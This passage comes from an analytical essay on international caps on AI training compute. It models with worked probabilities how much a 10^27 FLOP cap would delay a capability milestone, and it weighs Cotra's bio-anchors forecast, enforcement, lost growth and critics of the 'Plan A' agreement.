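The recommendation combines several of the options. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. After extraordinary events, a country could withdraw by giving four months' notice.

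Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken about that long, so the signatories could respond to an outsider that was building one. In the running example, the breakout time after three years is 36 days, less than a third of the notice period. The notice would give the other parties time to prepare if inspectors stayed and the cap still applied until the notice period ended.

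Letting the new body set the conditions later makes sense, since researchers should know more about the risks by then. But this gives great power to any country that wants the limit to end, because that country can refuse both the conditions and the extension. In the running example, the overhang would be 200-fold after five years with no limit on chips. The parties could reduce this danger by agreeing at the start to raise the cap in steps if the talks failed.

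If the parties extend the limit by two years but keep the cap at 10^27 FLOP, developers can still reach the milestone without breaking the rule. At g = 3.5, they do so after 5.5 years, six months into the extension. To prevent this, the parties would have to lower the cap or slow algorithmic research well before then.

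## Combining the steps into a range of outcomes

In the running example so far, the milestone has required exactly 10^30 FLOP with date-0 algorithms. The real requirement is unknown, so a better forecast replaces that number with a probability distribution and gives the probability that the milestone arrives by a given date.

### The chance of reaching the milestone within five years

Suppose log10(R), where R is the compute the milestone needs, is normally distributed with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 1.5. R then has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 3 × 10^28 and 3 × 10^31, and a 95% chance of lying between 10^27 and 10^33. The milestone arrives in time if R is no larger than the effective compute available by then:

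chance = Φ((log10(effective compute) − 30) ÷ 1.5)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above the mean.

Without a cap, the largest run reaches the physical ceiling of 2 × 10^29 FLOP before the fifth year, and algorithms improve 525-fold. Effective compute is then 1.05 × 10^32, which is 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance is about 91%. Under the cap of 10^27 FLOP, effective compute is 5.25 × 10^29 and the chance is about 43%. If the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress also halves, the chance falls to about 14%. The 14% figure applies to a stricter policy, because there is little reason to expect a cap on training runs alone to slow research so much.

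The cap lowers the chance that the milestone arrives within five years by about 49 percentage points (48.5 before rounding). This is the chance that R lies between 5.25 × 10^29 and 1.05 × 10^32. If R is lower, the milestone arrives within five years despite the cap, and if R is higher, it doesn't arrive in time even without one.

About 2% of the distribution lies below 10^27, where a date-0 training run would already have reached the milestone. An analyst who knows this hasn't happened can drop those cases, which changes the three chances to 91%, 41% and 12%. The correction is small here but would be larger for a distribution with a lower mean.

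### How the physical ceiling changes the effect of a cap

Now suppose that chips and power allow a largest run of only 10^28 FLOP. The capped developer's limit is lower than that, so its chance stays at 43%. The uncapped developer's chance falls from 91% to about 68%. With the same wording and enforcement, the cap now lowers the chance by about 26 percentage points instead of 49.

The effect of a policy limit therefore depends on how far it lies below the physical limit. A training cap would have less effect if the shortage of memory chips lasted a long time than if it ended next year. A higher physical limit would increase the cap's effect, but only until the growth rate became the constraint. If the physical limit were 2 × 10^30, fourfold yearly growth would take the largest run to only 10^30 by the fifth year, and the cap would remove 54 points.

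### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time. The percentages are chances that anyone reaches the milestone within five years.

| Assumption changed | Without the cap | With the cap | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 43% | 49 |
| Algorithmic progress is 3-fold a year | 87% | 34% | 53 |
| Algorithmic progress is 10-fold a year | 99.8% | 91% | 9 |
| The policy halves the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress | 91% | 14% | 77 |
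| A hidden project has 1% of the world's chips | 91% | 57% | 34 |
| A hidden project has 5% of the world's chips | 91% | 74% | 17 |
| An outsider starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and keeps pace | 91% | 88% | 4 |
| The cap ends after three years | 91% | 91% | 0 |
| The cap ends after three years, and chip stocks were frozen too | 91% | 73% | 18 |

If a cap covers everyone and lasts the full five years, its effect depends most on algorithmic progress (g). Across the values of g that are defensible on present evidence, the cap removes from 9 to 53 points, and a policy that also slows research removes 77. But a single uncapped outsider or an early end can make the cap almost useless, so an analyst should settle who is covered and for how long before putting much effort into estimating g.

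The result also depends on the measurement date. After ten years, the chance of reaching the milestone is 95% with the cap and over 99.9% without it. A fixed cap delays the milestone, so its apparent effect is large in the middle of the period and small at the end.

Greater uncertainty about R would reduce the cap's effect. If the standard deviation were 3 instead of 1.5, the cap would remove only 29 points, because R would more often be so low that the cap couldn't stop the milestone or so high that nobody could reach it even without the cap. Similarly, the cap would remove 12 points if the mean of log10(R) were 28, and 24 if it were 33.

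Because g is also uncertain, the final estimate should average over its possible values. Suppose an analyst gives a weight of 50% to g = 3.5, 30% to g = 10 and 20% to g ≈ 1.9 (half the logarithmic rate of 3.5), and uses the same weights with and without the cap. The chance is then 89% without the cap and 51% with it. This difference of 38 points is smaller than the difference at the central value of g, because the cap makes little difference when progress is fast.

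### Where such distributions come from

The best-known attempt to estimate R is Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI is transformative AI). Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, started mainly from the human brain. She assumed that a transformative model would perform about 10^16 FLOP for each second of its own experience, ten times her central estimate for the brain. Existing neural networks suggested that such a model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. She then used a scaling law to estimate how much experience it would need in training:

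training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per horizon × number of horizons

A horizon is roughly how long the model has to act before its performance can be measured. Cotra called its length her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Her median estimate of the compute required ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, depending on the horizon. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since then, the range falls to about 10^28 to 10^35 FLOP in late 2026. The running example's distribution overlaps the lower half of that range.

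She gave some weight to other anchors, including all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history, and combined them into one distribution. She then compared this with projected growth in compute and estimated that human-level AI would arrive around the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, judges that date about twenty years too late.

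The main mistake was in the estimate of algorithmic progress, not in the biology. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, based mostly on one study of image recognition, and said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. The measured rate was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at the expected rate and 12 years at the actual rate.

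By contrast, Alexander notes that removing the strange anchors and keeping only the human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. As in the running example, an error in R matters less than an error in the growth rate.

A later model by Tom Davidson accounted for AI's help with AI research and moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put measured growth rates into that model in 2025, it gave 2030. So the framework was useful once it had better inputs, but Cotra's original version had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher who reviewed the report two years after it came out, attributed this overconfidence partly to Cotra's use of single values instead of distributions for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency.

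Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, objected to the whole method. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected some new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. As of early 2026, Alexander saw no such shift, though he thought Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI sooner. The objection still applies to the running example, because a normal distribution doesn't account for a discovery that makes training compute unimportant. The low end of the distribution therefore deserves the least trust, yet it matters most to anyone deciding how low a cap should be.

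### What the chance of arrival leaves out

Two policies with the same chance of reaching the milestone by year five can lead to very different outcomes, for example in how quickly things change near the milestone. Just before a three-year cap ends, the chance that the milestone has arrived is 18%. If chips have accumulated during the cap, one training run raises that chance to 61%, an increase that would take 19 months without a cap.

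A global cap also affects who has the strongest models. It removes the leader's advantage in training compute, since smaller developers can increase their compute until they reach the cap, while the leader can't exceed it. After that, developers differ only in their methods, and more of them would approach the milestone at about the same time. This makes it less likely that one company dominates, but it gives inspectors more projects to watch.

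The same happens between countries. In Forethought's essay on Plan A, Davidson worries that the plan would bring China close to American levels of compute and give it access to every published algorithm. If the agreement then collapsed, China would be much better placed to win a race than it is today. He fears this could end in a single global dictatorship, but he still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship.

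People can also still misuse existing models, and matching those models takes less compute as algorithms improve. If the compute needed falls 60-fold a year (the high estimate for catching up), a model that took 10^27 FLOP to train can be matched with 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two. Both runs are legal under the example's cap, so the chance of misuse can rise steadily even while the frontier doesn't move.

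Enforcement can itself cause harm. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions but would let countries escalate to whatever means they have to disrupt a forbidden project. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) includes the destruction of infrastructure among the possible responses. Countries might never have to carry out such a threat if everyone believes it. But a forecast that includes the lives a cap might save should also include the chance that a government bombs a data center by mistake, or that the owner fights back.

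### Benefits lost or postponed

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at about even. They define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak within a year. Their main argument is that people could build AI workers, so higher output would pay for more AI workers, who would raise output again.

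If the milestone started growth of 30% a year in place of 3%, a delay of 2.9 years would leave world output at about half of what it would otherwise have been on any later date while the boom lasted:

(1.30 ÷ 1.03)^2.9 ≈ 2.0

The economy would still reach each level, but about two and a half years later. Most people would only have to wait for the benefits, but someone who dies of a disease that AI would have helped to cure in those years would lose them completely.

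The loss also depends on when the cap starts. If the models available then can't yet replace most workers, a training cap holds back the whole acceleration. If they can, companies can keep running more copies of them under the cap, so much of the growth can go ahead.

Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth. They think governments could enforce restrictions on training runs above about 10^27 FLOP for some time, because such runs need so much hardware. But the rewards for breaking the rules would be enormous, and better algorithms would make violations cheaper every year. The human brain shows that human-level intelligence can run on very little energy and data. They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

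Erdil and Besiroglu's historical example is England's attempt to keep Industrial Revolution technology to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled machines and blueprints abroad, and skilled workers emigrated despite the bans. The government eventually repealed the rules as futile. This is better evidence about export controls than about a global cap, since England was trying to stop others from using machines that it used freely itself. Unlike AI chips, textile machines also didn't depend on a handful of factories. Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether regulation could hold growth at its historical rate for several decades, so their conclusion is consistent with a cap that delays faster growth by three years.

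### How delay translates into risk

To judge whether a delay is worth its cost, a reader has to decide whether a later arrival would be safer. A rough formula is:

reduction in risk = fall in the chance of early arrival × (risk if early − risk if late)

Someone who thinks arrival within five years carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and later arrival a 5% risk would estimate that the cap reduces the total risk by 0.485 × 5, or about 2.4 percentage points. That is a large gain if the catastrophe is human extinction. But if the cap added a 3% chance of an equally terrible war, it would do more harm than good.

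If late arrival is just as dangerous as early arrival, the cap only postpones the danger. If late arrival is more dangerous, perhaps because the cap would end in a sudden race, the cap makes things worse. People who agree on every probability in the tables can therefore still reach opposite conclusions about the policy, because they disagree about how dangerous late arrival would be compared with early arrival.

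### Stopping because the danger point is unknown

The case for stopping and MIRI's low threshold both rest on the point that nobody knows which training run will produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of around a 10% chance of human extinction from AI, and point out that governments take strict precautions against far less likely disasters.

In the running example's distribution, if a model with 10^27 FLOP of effective compute hasn't reached the milestone, the next tenfold increase has a 7% chance of reaching it. For the two increases after that, the chances are 18% and 33%. Without a cap, each increase takes about ten and a half months. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify stopping. If it did, it would have justified stopping at GPT-2, when the same distribution gave almost no chance that the next model would reach the milestone. The argument for stopping becomes strong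 when the chance per step is substantial and a mistake can't be undone, and many experts think both are true now.

The same uncertainty counts against capping compute at today's level and doing nothing else, since the example's cap still leaves a 43% chance within five years. MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP does much better. A run of that size needs 5.5 years to match a date-0 run of 10^27 FLOP if g = 3.5, but only three years if g = 10.

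Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would prevent some beneficial AI from being built, cause losses in financial markets, give up the American lead and add some risk of authoritarian rule. They think that a halt might have to last decades, and that five years could reduce the risk from AI substantially but might not be enough. A reader who agrees with them that alignment is very hard will see little benefit in a delay unless it is long, which is why the people who fear AI most can be unimpressed by a delay of a few months.

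Whether governments could keep such an agreement going for decades is much less certain. In his talk, Scher uses arms control and the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals as precedents, but he says both differ from AI. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI. The market for the banned chemicals was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion when he spoke. He also calls verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points. In the plan's favor, a country that builds a misaligned superintelligence endangers itself too. Governments that believe this therefore have much less reason to cheat than they would with nuclear weapons, but those that doubt it still have strong reason to cheat.

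### Slowing down

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. The group rejects a complete shutdown mainly because it expects any shutdown agreement to break down eventually. In the meantime, people would go without the benefits of AI, which would make them less willing to support the agreement. Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers" and that people have to avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the growth.

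This position depends on late arrival being much safer than early arrival. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that it would be. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he predicts that people using AI to work on alignment will probably settle on wrong answers, then go ahead when they should back off. He still sees some value in trying, because the evidence might persuade governments to shut development down. Kokotajlo himself puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A, and defends the plan only because he considers the alternatives worse.

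If Soares is right, a slowdown reduces risk only if people are willing to turn it into a stop. If alignment turns out to be fairly easy, companies might manage without a slowdown, and it would be mostly wasted. The case for slowing down is strongest if the problem is hard enough to need extra years but not decades. Nobody has good evidence about how likely that is, so it makes sense to keep the ability to slow down even before deciding to use it. OpenAI has accepted something close to this. In a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company says AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

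### Doubting that the gain is worth the cost

Some opponents of limits don't expect superintelligence at all, or don't think it would be so powerful. Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, finds Plan A so implausible that he struggles to know where to begin, and describes an "epistemic chasm" between the two sides. For someone who puts the risk near zero, any cap does more harm than good. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan, though he thinks their premise is wrong.

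However, that premise settles the question only for someone who is very confident in it. A person who thinks it has a 10% chance of being wrong, and who would in that case accept the earlier calculation's figures of 10% and 5%, would still estimate that a cap reduces the risk by about 0.24 percentage points. Governments pay a lot to avoid smaller risks of lesser disasters. But this person could reasonably prefer to prepare for a cap and wait for clearer evidence, especially if the preparation is cheap.

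Others accept the risk is real but fear the power that limits would give to governments. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), also by Alexander, tries to estimate how intrusive the limits would be. Plan A would require chip factories, buyers and data centers to register and accept inspections, much as American makers and sellers of Xanax do. Alexander expects chip prices to rise by perhaps a few percent. He estimates that the chip industry's regulatory burden would rise from about the 50th percentile of American industries to about the 95th. The rules would not cover ordinary laptops, because training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers.

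Alexander counts Plan A's ban on new open-weight models as a loss of freedom. Plan A tries to make up for it by requiring companies to publish their algorithms, and it predicts that about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute in 2035. Alexander is less hopeful, because a government could adopt the ban without the publication requirement.

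His comparison with medicines seems fair for the first years of a limit. It is weaker for later years because better algorithms can cut the compute needed to train a given AI to a third each year, while the ingredients needed to make Xanax stay about the same. If algorithms keep improving, Erdil and Besiroglu expect that enforcement would eventually require surveillance almost everywhere. Plan A avoids this problem only if it holds back algorithmic progress. It also says that a boom in consumer hardware might require taxes on ordinary chips, or a redesign that makes them unable to train AI. The fear that controls will gradually expand is therefore reasonable, even though the initial rules are fairly ordinary.

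Doing nothing also concentrates power. Scher and colleagues think that on the present path, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling the first superintelligence. Someone who opposes limits because they give regulators power has to explain why that outcome is less likely or less bad. The answer may depend on the government, since a limit that a legislature can repeal and courts can review threatens freedom much less than the same limit under an unaccountable government.

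### A checklist of common errors

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Quoting a delay without its assumed rate of algorithmic progress | The estimate gives years but no value of g. |
| Leaving out the physical ceiling | Compute without the policy grows at the same rate forever, so the policy's effect grows forever too. |
| Treating a reporting threshold as a cap | The forecast has training runs stopping at a number that the law only requires developers to report. |
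| Mixing number formats | Two estimates for the same hardware differ by a factor of almost exactly two. |
| Using a catch-up rate for a first arrival | A forecast for a capability that nobody has reached uses g = 60. |
| Counting the same gain twice | The analyst takes g from benchmark scores and then adds a separate bonus for longer reasoning. |
| Ignoring outsiders | The delay for the capped companies is the same as the delay for the world. |
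| Leaving out the end of the limit | The estimate stops on the day the cap expires, just before the largest training runs begin. |
| Treating an uncertain input as certain | The result is a single date, or a probability that comes from a single value of g. |
| Reading the chance of arrival as the chance of harm | The policy's benefit is the same whether or not anyone uses the extra time. |
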